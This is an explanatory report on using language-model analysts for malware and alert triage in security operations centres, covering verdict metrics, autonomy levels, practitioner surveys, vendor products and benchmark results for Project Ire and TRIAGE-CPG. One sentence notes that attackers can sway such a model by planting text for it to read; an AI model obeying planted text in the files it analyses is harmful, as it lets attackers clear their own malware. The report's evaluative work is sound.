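# AI-assisted malware triage in the enterprise: how far it can be relied on, and how people and other defences limit its errors

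## What is malware triage, and what does an AI analyst do in it?

Malware is software written to steal from, spy on or damage the computers it runs on. Malware triage is the first decision a security team makes about a suspicious file or alert. The team can clear it (judge it harmless and close it), flag it as malicious, or escalate it to someone with more time and better tools. Human analysts have traditionally made this decision with help from scanners and scripts, but increasingly an AI analyst makes or prepares it. In this report, an AI analyst is a system built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that examines a file or alert and returns a verdict with reasons.

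### The team and its queue

Triage is the daily work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 practitioners and found that close to 100% of SOCs do alerting and triage. Some organisations buy first-line triage from an outside firm, which passes the harder cases back to internal staff.

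Many SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) assigns alert monitoring and triage to tier 1. Tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates and contains attacks, tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and examines malware in depth, and tier 4 handles policy and risk. An AI analyst that does triage is therefore doing tier-1 work, though it may use tier-3 tools.

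Several sources feed the triage queue. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, records what programs do there, and raises an alert when the behaviour looks wrong. EDR is the most important source in practice. According to a SANS Institute press release, *SANS 2025 SOC Survey Exposes Critical Gaps* (2025), 85% of SOC analysts name endpoint alerts as their main trigger for a response. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American not-for-profit, rates endpoint data as generally more informative than network traffic for confirming an intrusion. Email filters add attachments and links that they could not classify as safe or malicious.

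The SIEM (security information and event management) system collects logs from across the network and lets analysts search them. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), it produces an alert when logged activity matches a rule or departs from a baseline of normal activity. Teams tend to write these rules broadly, so a rule often correctly matches legitimate activity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting alerts "benign triggers", and an analyst can dismiss them only after checking local context.

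### One program, from alert to verdict

Suppose an employee in the accounts department downloads a small Windows program that supposedly converts invoices. The EDR software has no record of it and raises an alert.

The easiest check is a reputation lookup. The analyst computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and searches for it in a service such as VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines. If many engines detect the file, it is very likely malware. But a new file has no reputation, and the engines may disagree about one they have seen. In *TRIAGE-CPG*, Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of 1,000 Windows programs to test AI triage. They counted programs with zero VirusTotal detections as harmless and those with ten or more as malware. They left out programs with one to nine detections, which are the unclear cases where a real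 analyst would want help.

If the lookup is inconclusive, the analyst turns to static analysis, which means examining the program without running it. Some information is easy to extract from a Windows program, including its headers, its embedded resources, and the list of operating-system functions it imports. To study the machine code, the analyst can use a decompiler such as Ghidra, which translates it into something resembling source code. Botacin (2024) surveyed 21 professional malware analysts and found that decompilers were very popular with them. Analysts don't usually read everything a decompiler produces, because programs can be very large. The programs that Sava and colleagues collected had a median of about 300 functions (the separate blocks of code that make up a program) and a mean near 1,200, and the largest had more than 49,000.

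Packing is also a well-known obstacle to static analysis. A packer compresses or encrypts a program's real code and puts it inside a wrapper, which restores the code in memory when the program starts. An analyst who opens the file without running it sees the wrapper and what looks like random data. Legitimate software companies also pack their products, to shrink them or protect them from copying. Sava and colleagues found that 33% of the harmless programs in their test set and 29% of the malicious ones were wrapped in packers, protectors or installers, so a wrapper alone is little evidence that a file is malicious.

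Analysts can get past the wrapper with dynamic analysis, which means running the program in a sandbox, an isolated and disposable machine, and watching what it does. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the sandbox records the processes the program starts, the files and system settings it changes, its calls to the operating system and its network traffic. The analyst can then observe behaviour that they could only infer from static analysis. But a file that does nothing malicious in the sandbox may still be malware. Some malware acts only after a delay or a particular event, as *Using Static and Dynamic Malware features to perform Malware Ascription* (2021) points out, and some detects the sandbox and does nothing. Running every file is also slow and expensive, so many teams prefer to use the sandbox only on files that already look suspicious.

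Finally, the analyst searches the logs around the event to find out which program launched the converter, whether the converter contacted an outside server, and whether it is on forty other machines because the IT department installed it that morning. The analyst uses the answers to make a decision. The order of these steps can vary. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, identified five common workflows among the professionals they studied.

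### Judging a file and judging an alert

The invoice converter raised two questions that are easy to run together: is this file malicious, and does this alert belong to an attack?

An analyst can judge a file mostly from the file itself, because its code and its behaviour in a sandbox are much the same whichever company received it. An alert is a claim that something happened at a certain time on a certain machine, so checking it requires the surrounding logs and knowledge of what is normal there. An alert can be real even when every file involved is clean, because attackers often use administration tools that are already part of the operating system (the Australian Cyber Security Centre discusses this practice as "living off the land").

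Sometimes an analyst has no file to examine. Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark from the logs of a simulated enterprise under attack, and 220 of its 225 attack-related alerts came from two rules about error responses on a web server. A decompiler would not help to investigate those alerts. Skill at reading malicious code is therefore weak evidence of skill at investigating alerts, and vice versa.

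### Three outcomes with unequal costs

If the analyst wrongly escalates the invoice converter, a colleague spends an hour on it, finds nothing and closes the case. A wrong flag does more harm, because a flag often sets off a response. Many SOCs use SOAR software (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries out prepared steps such as cutting a machine off from the network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can treat ordinary behaviour as an incident and disrupt services. Still, the team is likely to find out about the mistake, because people tend to complain when their computers stop working.

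Wrongly clearing malware is different because nothing prompts anyone to look again. Sava and colleagues describe this error as hard to recover from because the sample leaves the analysis queue, and Tsegai and colleagues say the same of closed alerts. This error is the reason for having a third verdict, because a system that must answer "harmless" or "malicious" will clear some files it had good reason to be unsure about.

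The three outcomes also make errors harder to count. The invented counts below describe an AI analyst that receives 10,000 files, of which 100 are malware.

| | Flagged | Escalated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 396 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 169 | 416 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The ten cleared pieces of malware are misses, or false negatives. The 99 flagged harmless files are false alarms, or false positives. Four measures follow:

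- **Recall** is the share of all malware that the system catches. It is 70% if only a flag counts as a catch, and 90% if an escalation counts too.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless files that the system leaves alone. It is 99% if only a flag counts against the system, and 95% if a harmless file must actually be cleared.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged files that really are malware: 70 of 169, or 41%.
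- **The base rate** is the share of malware among everything that arrives, here 1%.

Sava and colleagues report results under both readings. They call the one in which only a flag counts "strict" and the one that gives credit for escalating malware "triage". They then average recall and specificity into a single figure, balanced accuracy. For the table that gives 84.5% on the strict reading and 92.5% on the triage reading, from the same verdicts on the same files. Whoever quotes an accuracy figure for AI triage should say which reading it uses. (Escalating everything is no way to cheat: recall would be 100%, specificity zero, and the average 50%, the same as guessing.)

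Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the 10,000 files were malware, the same system would flag 3,500 malicious files and 50 harmless ones, and its precision would rise from 41% to almost 99%. Researchers often test on evenly balanced sets like this. Sava and colleagues did so, and they caution that the mix of files in their escalation queue should not be taken as an estimate of what a deployed system would produce.

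Real base rates are hard to determine. In different passages, Mohsin and colleagues cite other work that puts the share of SOC alerts that are false positives at as much as 80%, at 90%, and at up to 99%. Taken at face value, these figures imply a base rate for alert triage of between 1% and 20%. The benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues has a base rate of 18%, near the top of that range.

Ten of the 9,415 files in the cleared column are malware, and they make up a tenth of all the malware that arrived. Only about one cleared file in a thousand is malware, so a manager who spot-checked a hundred cleared files would most likely find no malware.

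### Classifiers and language-model analysts

Security products used machine learning long before language models. An older malware classifier turns each file into a list of numbers describing features such as its size, how random its contents look and which system functions it imports. Engineers train the classifier on files that people have already labelled, and it returns a score for each new file. The team flags any file that scores above a chosen threshold. These classifiers are fast and do well on threats that resemble their training data. According to Mohsin and colleagues, they commonly perform poorly on new kinds of attack, need frequent retraining and depend on costly labels.

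A language-model analyst works on text. It can read decompiled code, sandbox reports and log entries, choose which tool to run next, and write down why it reached its verdict. The system that Sava and colleagues built shows the steps for a single file:

1. A fixed formula, with no language model involved, ranks the program's functions and picks about a tenth of them, within set limits (normally at least 10 and never more than 75).
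2. The model reads each chosen function. It writes a summary, a suspicion score between zero and one, the capabilities that the code supports, and the strongest innocent explanations.
3. The model follows the calls between functions and may read up to 30 more.
4. In a last stage the model can consult only the notes collected so far. It returns "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", with a report, and "suspicious" means escalation.

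With the best-scoring model, this came to about 40 functions per program. A "benign" verdict from such a system means that the model found nothing damning in a small, chosen sample of the code.

Tsegai and colleagues make a similar distinction between old and new automation for alerts. Earlier systems process evidence by a fixed procedure, whereas an agent (a language model that can use tools) can decide what else to look for when the evidence is insufficient. Tsegai and colleagues also value the agent's written rationale, because a human analyst can inspect and overrule it.

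That advantage is real but easy to overrate. Sava and colleagues counted how often the final reports cited particular functions, and noted that this measures whether a model used the evidence, not whether its conclusions were right. They did not compare their system with trained classifiers or commercial detectors, so their results give no reason to think that a language model is more accurate. A team can also adjust a classifier's threshold to trade recall against specificity, whereas the language models in their test struck very different balances under the same instructions. An attacker can also sway a language model by planting text for it to read.

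### How much the AI decides

The same AI analyst can hold very different amounts of power, and it helps to separate three degrees.

At the lowest level of autonomy, the AI assists a person who runs the investigation. Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* describes software that connects an AI agent to the more than 200 tools in REMnux, his Linux toolkit for malware analysis. The analyst asks the questions, and the agent plans, runs the tools and interprets their output. The software supplies reminders, such as that a system function one tool reports as a capability appears in most ordinary Windows programs. Zeltser wants analysts to treat the agent's conclusions as hypotheses to verify.

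One step up, the AI carries out the whole investigation of the invoice converter and recommends a verdict, which takes effect only after a person approves it. This is the strict meaning of "human in the loop". At the highest degree, the verdict takes effect without approval, and people see the case only in a later audit, if at all.

Mohsin and colleagues divide the same ground into five levels, from manual work at Level 0 to almost full autonomy at Level 4, and they offer a formula for choosing among them:

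A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

In this formula, A is the autonomy to grant, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the team's trust in the system, all on a scale from zero to one, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Complexity and risk lower autonomy, and trust raises it. These are sensible factors to include, but the formula gives trust too much influence. When T reaches 1, the last bracket becomes zero and the formula gives full autonomy however dangerous a mistake would be.

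A SOC can also easily misjudge which degree it is at. Teams think to require approval for isolating a server, but they can overlook closing an alert because it looks like doing nothing. If the AI closes alerts without asking anyone, its verdicts already take effect without approval, and wrongly closed alerts are the hardest errors to notice.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC work. Most practice seems to be some way short of full autonomy anyway. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The rest used them individually, without consistent checks on the output.

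## Why do security teams want AI to make the first judgement, and why do others object?

The main argument for letting AI judge first is that many SOCs leave a large share of their alerts unexamined. The published figures on alert overload support this, but they differ widely, and many come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem.

### More alerts than analysts can examine

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, while the mean was close to 1,000 because the largest organisations received far more. A thorough investigation took a median of about 45 minutes. Investigating 100 alerts at that rate would take 75 hours a day, or more than nine eight-hour shifts, yet 18% of the SOCs had fewer than five full-time analysts.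 Those SOCs presumably receive fewer alerts than the median, but even a third as many would occupy three analysts all day.

On average, these organisations left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated. Other surveys found higher shares. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) gives 40% for an earlier Prophet survey of nearly 300 people. Crogl, another seller of AI for security operations, commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 practitioners, whose organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated only 37% of them (BriefGlance, *AI Overload*, 2026). The surveys had different respondents and may have defined "investigate" differently, so the fall from 40% to 28% in Prophet's figures is weak evidence that SOCs are catching up.

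In the 2026 Prophet survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning it put customer data at risk or threatened to disrupt the business. Also, 40% had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Alerts that a disabled rule would have raised don't appear in any backlog, so the reported shares are probably too low.

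Security teams could hire more analysts instead, but they would need many of them. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which an AI vendor sponsored, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each alert ten minutes. Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* reports that practitioners name a lack of skilled staff as their biggest barrier. In Crowley's survey, 32% of practitioners thought that management paid close attention to hiring and retention, compared with 59% of security leaders.

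Fatigue makes it harder for a SOC to keep its analysts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traces burnout to workload, weak support from management and the volume of false alarms. In the 2026 Prophet survey, 37% of respondents gave reducing burnout and turnover as a reason to adopt AI.

Suspicious files arrive faster than analysts can clear them, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, which describes an AI system for classifying programs. The best verdicts require full reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its machine code), which is slow, expensive and requires an expert. Microsoft gives no figure for the shortage of people who can do it.

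### When the alternative is no examination

Even a mediocre AI analyst is an improvement if nobody would otherwise look at an alert. Suppose that attacks are spread evenly across the queue, and that analysts examine 72% of alerts and recognise every attack they examine, so the team misses 28% of attacks. If an AI analyst that recognises 70% of attacks takes only the alerts nobody was reading, the misses fall to about 8%, but if it takes over the whole queue, they rise to 30%.

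Real analysts make mistakes too, which favours the AI. But teams probably neglect the alerts that look least dangerous, so the AI may find fewer attacks among them. The backlog is therefore a good reason to use AI on unread alerts, but a weaker reason to have it replace analysts on the alerts they already read. Kohgadai reports that the teams with the largest gains use AI on the whole queue. That is safe only if the AI is about as accurate as the analysts, or if the analysts keep examining the alerts they examined before.

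### Attackers' speed

A slow verdict can also come too late to stop an intruder from spreading. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. It averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In the 2026 Prophet survey, an alert waited an average of 55 minutes before an analyst opened it.

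*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a related change in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, which is hard for a team that can't get through its queue.

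Some attacks are slower. Mandiant found that in 2025 attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them (the "dwell time"), and 122 days in espionage cases. Against an intruder who stays that long, waiting a day for a correct verdict is better than getting a wrong one in a minute.

### Does AI-written malware force SOCs to automate?

Vendors often add that attackers now use AI too. CrowdStrike reports that activity by groups that use AI rose 89% in a year. This figure doesn't show how much malware AI has written or whether that malware is harder to catch.

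For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI and searched for them in data from customers' computers. Only 12 (3%) had appeared on production endpoints. Most of the others were research demonstrations, samples that organisations used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware carrying the name of an AI product. Palo Alto's existing tools raised alerts for all 12, using the same sandboxes and behavioural analysis that catch conventional malware.

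The count has several weaknesses. The endpoint data cover only December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before publication, so they can't rule out a later rise. The collection criteria were so broad that a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename qualified, which lowers the 3% figure. The search also began with samples already linked to AI, so it would miss AI-written malware that nobody had recognised as such. One of the 12 samples, a fake recipe application, turned up at more than 50 organisations, so the number of samples doesn't show how many incidents there were.

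Arctic Wolf, another security company, gives a more worrying account. It considers AI assistance a routine part of malware development, and 39% of the samples it analysed had no signature-based antivirus detections when collected. The two findings are compatible because signature scanners look for known code, which AI makes easier to rewrite, while behavioural tools watch what a program does. Arctic Wolf also linked only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware to known targeted attacks. Kutscher, for Mandiant, does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

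AI-written malware is therefore a good reason to have automated behavioural detection, which many organisations already own, but so far it does little to justify letting a language model give verdicts. The backlog and the speed of intrusions are better reasons for that.

### What SOC practitioners think

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, six were managers or chief information security officers (CISOs), and three were red teamers, who test defences by simulating attacks. In interviews that averaged 79 minutes, each participant listed possible uses of language models, placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. The interviewer then asked the participant to argue against that workflow and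 to rate five risks.

The researchers identified 15 uses for AI in six groups: security engineering, incident detection, incident analysis, incident response, communication, and knowledge. Participants were happiest for AI to do repetitive work on text. They rated writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (information about current attackers and their methods) as useful and feasible, and some SOCs already used AI for reports in production. A majority rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

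Opinions of triage were more mixed. Participants thought an AI triage tool was feasible and valuable, especially if it could consult past alerts, but most wanted it to assist an analyst rather than decide alone. However, the CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated the triage of "impossible traveler" alerts, which a system raises when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. One analyst thought delay was more dangerous than a wrong verdict, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. This argument is fair for false alarms but doesn't cover attacks that the tool wrongly clears.

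Only a few participants considered using language models for malware analysis. They could imagine a model summarising what a program did in a sandbox, but thought models could not reliably untangle deliberately obscured code. Thurner and colleagues classed these views as expectations rather than experience, so the views are much weaker evidence than measured results such as those for Project Ire.

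Despite their doubts, many participants were keen to adopt the technology because they felt that competitors and attackers left them little choice. "There's no turning back now," one engineer said. Nearly all of them mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before the model answers, as a precaution, but only one reported using it.

Interviews can show what practitioners fear and why, but not how often an AI analyst is wrong or how many SOCs share these views. The participants volunteered for a study about language models, most came from Western Europe, and they may have exaggerated how carefully they check AI output. The conference's reviewers were also concerned that the study marks a finding as "experience-based" if even one participant had relevant experience. The models improved during the 15 months of interviews, so some of the complaints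 are probably out of date. Thurner and colleagues expect the organisational problems to outlast the limits of current models.

### Three objections and their replies

Participants worried most about missed attacks. SOCs have traditionally complained about false alarms, but when analysts stop checking the alerts an AI clears, missing a real attack becomes the greater danger. One CISO said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Participants rated over-reliance highest of the five risks. One SOC manager described how people might skip one review and then another because the tool works well, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it.

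Defenders of AI triage can answer that a SOC with a backlog is already missing attacks. A majority of the participants also suggested making the model lean towards false positives and leaving the final check to people. This should reduce missed attacks, but it sends more cases back to analysts, and a shortage of analysts was the reason for using AI. The number of analysts a team has therefore limits how many extra false positives it can handle.

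Another complaint is that general-purpose models lack information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. About half of the participants blamed poor context for unreliable answers, and one engineer put this down to SOCs that could not supply the right data. The natural response is to give the model the missing context. Microsoft says its phishing agent learns from analysts' feedback and adapts to the organisation's environment.

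This reply is sound in principle, but it depends on a great deal of work. In the Ponemon survey, 49% of practitioners named normalising data from different security tools as an obstacle, according to BriefGlance. None of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees reported a triage tool that used historical alerts. This objection is weaker for files than for alerts.

The last objection is that it may be unclear who is accountable when the AI is wrong. One CISO asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor is responsible if a model clears an attack. If ransomware then encrypts a customer's data, the customer will want an answer. But an organisation already has to answer for the mistakes of its scanners and staff, and it can decide who is responsible for the AI's decisions before switching it on. An AI analyst may also leave a fuller record than a hurried person would, which would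 help investigators establish what went wrong, though it couldn't settle who was responsible. Of the three objections, this one depends least on better technology, because managers can resolve it by assigning responsibility.

### What current products do

Several companies already sell AI analysts. The four products below all return a verdict, not just a summary, but they differ in what happens after the verdict.

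Corelight's Agentic Triage makes recommendations for analysts to act on. According to Help Net Security's *Corelight's Agentic Triage turns SOC alerts into evidence-backed investigations*, it investigates the highest-risk entities in a customer's environment every day and gives a verdict, along with every query it ran and all the evidence it used. An analyst can then force a logout or reset a password with one click.

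Google's agent can recommend or act, depending on how the customer sets it up. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how the agent searches logs, looks up threat intelligence and reconstructs the sequence of programs behind an alert, in 60 seconds on average. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains how to connect the agent's verdict to an automatic response. If the agent is highly confident that an alert is a false positive, the software closes it, and less certain cases go to an analyst. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* says analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions", but these apparently don't include closing an alert, even though the alert could be a real attack.

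According to Microsoft's documentation, its Phishing Triage Agent sorts the suspicious emails that employees report into real threats and false positives, and resolves the false positives autonomously. Microsoft is extending the agent to some identity and cloud alerts, though this feature is still in preview.

Project Ire classifies files as malicious or benign. Microsoft plans to include it in its Defender security software as Binary Analyzer. Microsoft also says that some of Ire's findings were strong enough to justify automatic blocking, so the system could block files itself as well as recommend what to do with them.

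Vendors' claims about time saved are marketing figures. According to TechInformed, Corelight claims that its agent makes triage up to ten times faster, and Google claims a reduction from 30 minutes to 60 seconds. Users report smaller savings, with AI cutting investigation time by about a third on average in the 2026 Prophet survey, which also comes from a vendor. One likely reason is that vendors time only the agent's work, while a person still has to read the result. Time savings also don't measure how often the agent's verdicts are right. Google tests this by comparing them with human experts' verdicts, according to Google Cloud.

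Most teams still give the AI fairly little autonomy. In Kohgadai's 2026 figures, 13% limited it to read-only triage and 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, 13% extended this to medium-risk ones, and nobody granted full autonomy. But only 57% required a person to review every verdict before closing the case, so the other 43% seem to let at least some cases close without human review. Only about 100 of the 250 respondents were using AI at all.

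## How accurately does AI judge suspicious files?

In published tests, the better AI systems are usually right when they flag a file as malicious, but they also miss a lot of malware, especially in large or packed files. Most of the evidence comes from two systems that examine Windows programs: Microsoft's Project Ire and TRIAGE-CPG, which Sava and colleagues built.

### Project Ire

Microsoft announced Project Ire in August 2025. The system is meant to do the work of an expert reverse engineer, without knowing where a file came from. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the process:

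1. Automated tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts that deserve a closer look.
2. Decompilers and analysis frameworks reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of the orders in which the program's pieces of code can run.
3. The language model works through the important functions, calls further tools where it needs them, and summarises what each function does.
4. The system adds each result to a "chain of evidence", a log that a person can audit later.
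5. A validator checks the claims in the report against this log, with the help of statements written by Microsoft's own reverse engineers.
6. The system writes its final report and classifies the file as malicious or benign. It has no third verdict for escalation.

In one of Microsoft's examples, Ire analysed a tool for disabling antivirus software and correctly identified the code that shuts antivirus programs down. It also misidentified another function as a defence against debugging, and the validator marked that claim as unsupported. A check like this can catch claims that go beyond the evidence, but it can't find malicious code that the model never examined.

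Microsoft first tested Ire on Windows drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the files correctly, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, and it flagged 2% of the harmless drivers. This was probably a fairly easy test, because the language models may have seen descriptions of the malicious drivers in training, and software from Windows Update is clearly legitimate.

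The second test was much harder. It used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify, and which were waiting for an expert to review them. All of them were newer than the models' training data. Precision was 0.89 and the false-alarm rate was 4%, but recall was only 0.26. (The 0.89 describes Ire's flags, not the share of malware it caught.)

These rates imply that a little over half of the files, or roughly 2,200, were malware. Ire would have flagged about 570 of those and missed about 1,600, and it would also have left about 1,700 harmless files unflagged. Nearly half of the unflagged files were therefore malware, so a "benign" verdict was right only slightly more than half the time. The flags were still useful, because each correct one gave the experts an answer on a file that no other tool had been able to classify. But the test does not support letting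 Ire clear files of this kind.

The later results are more limited. Microsoft's project page gives the driver figures but not those from the harder test. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* described a single file, a variant of a known backdoor (a program that gives an attacker remote access). Only one of 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal detected the file when Microsoft picked it up on 28 May, and seven of 70 did a week later. Ire judged it malicious in a single run, using only decompiler-based tools. One function's name suggested that it handled a network driver, but the function actually made the malware restart at each login. Ire reported the name as suspicious without wrongly claiming that the program intercepted network traffic.

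This is a good result on a file that most antivirus products missed, but it doesn't give an error rate, because it is only one file and Microsoft had gone looking for samples that behaved like the known backdoor. In 2025, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, mentioned cases in which Ire disagreed with a human expert and turned out to be right. Those cases don't give an error rate either, and nobody can interpret them without knowing how often the expert was right instead.

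### How TRIAGE-CPG chooses what to read

Sava and colleagues, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and from Google, published a more detailed test in November 2026. They studied how different language models behave when they must judge a program after reading only a small part of it. They gave every model the same tools, instructions and limits to make the comparison fair.

The system first decompiles the program and builds a code property graph (the "CPG" in the name), which records how the parts of the program relate to each other. The models in this test used only one layer of the graph, which shows which functions call which. A formula then gives each function f an "evidence priority score":

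EPS(f) = 0.25 PR(f) + 0.50 B(f) + 0.25 C(f)

PR(f) measures how prominent the function is as a caller of other functions. B(f) is 1 if the function calls something outside the program, typically a service that Windows provides, and either calls no other function in the program or is called by none of them. Otherwise B(f) is 0. C(f) is the length of the function's code on a logarithmic scale, relative to the longest function in the program. The formula therefore favours long functions and functions that deal with the operating system, which a program needs to open files or contact a server.

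The model reads the highest-scoring functions first. In the second stage, it follows calls to other functions and can stop whenever it judges the evidence sufficient. The instructions for the final verdict include a warning that failing to find a capability does not prove its absence.

The researchers divided their 1,000 programs into three sets. They used 200 to choose the weights in the formula, trying 70 combinations, and another 200 to settle the remaining design choices. They kept the last 600, half of them malware, for a final comparison of eight models. Three were Google's Gemini models and five were open-weight models, which an organisation can download and run on its own computers.

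### Eight models under the same rules

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. It flagged 65% of the malware, escalated 12% and cleared 23%. It also cleared 94% of the harmless files. Its balanced accuracy was 0.805 on the strict reading and 0.855 on the triage reading, which gives credit for escalating malware. The test included 300 pieces of malware, so the 65% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

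DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged nearly as much malware but behaved very differently otherwise. The published percentages work out to these numbers of files:

| | Malware flagged | Malware escalated | Malware cleared | Harmless flagged | Harmless escalated | Harmless cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 195 | 37 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 281 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 181 | 109 | 10 | 63 | 137 | 100 |

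A team that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with DeepSeek would cut its misses from 68 to 10, but it would have to deal with 200 harmless files flagged or escalated, up from 19. Most of the files DeepSeek escalated were harmless, while 84% of those Gemini escalated were malware.

Of the models that Sava and colleagues describe in detail, Gemma 4 26B was the most inclined to treat files as suspicious. It flagged 88% of the malware but also flagged or escalated at least 63% of the harmless files. Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the more cautious models about flagging. It agreed with Gemma 4 26B on only 48% of the files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 agreed on 78%. Neither a model's size nor whether it was open-weight predicted its behaviour. GLM 5.2 was the best open-weight model, about five points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the triage reading.

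Models that read more code weren't more accurate. In the second stage, the average number of additional functions read per program ranged from 3.6 to 14, depending on the model. The highest-scoring model was among those that read the least, and the lowest-scoring one was among those that read the most. Passing one model's escalated files to a second model shortened the queue but barely changed the accuracy.

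These differences are much larger than the random variation between runs. Language models can give different answers to the same question, even on their most predictable setting. To measure this variation, the researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, three times on 200 files. The runs agreed on 91% of the verdicts, and most of the disagreements were changes to or from "suspicious". Balanced accuracy moved by only 1.5 points because the changes largely cancelled out. For an individual file, though, a 9% chance of disagreement is substantial, and the figure may differ for the other seven models.

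The choice of model therefore determines much of a SOC's triage policy, including how many misses it accepts and how much work its analysts get. A manager who chose by balanced accuracy alone would pick Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged 68 of 300 malware samples safe. That might suit a team with few reviewers and good defences behind the AI, but a team with more reviewers might prefer a model that misses less malware, even if its balanced accuracy is lower.

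### Large files, wrapped files and missed leads

Accuracy fell as files got larger. When a program was too large to examine properly, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 tended not to flag it, while Gemma 4 26B tended to flag it. Gemini flagged 78% of the malware in the smallest fifth of files but only 33% in the largest fifth, and it correctly cleared at least 95% of clean files at every size. GLM followed the same pattern, with its detection rate falling from 73% to 35%. Gemma flagged at least 80% of the malware at every size, but the share of clean files it correctly cleared fell from 73% to 17%.

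The reading limits are a likely cause. A model could read at most 105 functions, which is all of a small program but only about 2% of one with 5,000 functions.

Packed files caused trouble at every size. The test counted a file as wrapped if a standard identification tool recognised a packer, a protector or an installer around it. This table gives the share of wrapped files under each verdict, averaged over the eight models:

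| Verdict | Share of the malware that was wrapped | Share of the harmless files that were wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19% | 44% |
| Escalated | 61% | 37% |
| Cleared | 44% | 28% |
| All files | 29% | 33% |

Wrapped files were over-represented both among the malware that the models cleared and among the harmless files that they flagged. Their share was highest among escalated malware, at 61% on average and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Escalation is the right response to a wrapped file, because someone can then unpack it or run it in a sandbox. But the models did not escalate consistently, and they cleared some wrapped malware after examining little more than the wrapper.

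Packing also makes older kinds of detector miss more malware. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) describes a trained classifier that looks at the system functions a program imports. Its recall was about five percentage points lower on packed files than on unpacked ones, because a packed file reveals only the imports its wrapper needs.

In a test on 200 files, letting Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read further after its first selection mainly cleared up false alarms and did not reliably recover missed malware. The researchers switched this second stage on and off under nine settings to see whether it could make up for a poor first selection. Further reading corrected the verdict on 30 harmless files and made it wrong on 11. Among the malware, it corrected nine verdicts and made 18 wrong, a difference small enough to be chance.

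Sava and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If the first functions include something that looks suspicious but is harmless, the surrounding code can resolve the doubt. If they include nothing suspicious, the model has nothing to investigate further. The model was also no better than a random draw at choosing further functions. Its one advantage was stopping after about five, while the random procedures read between 11 and 25 for the same accuracy.

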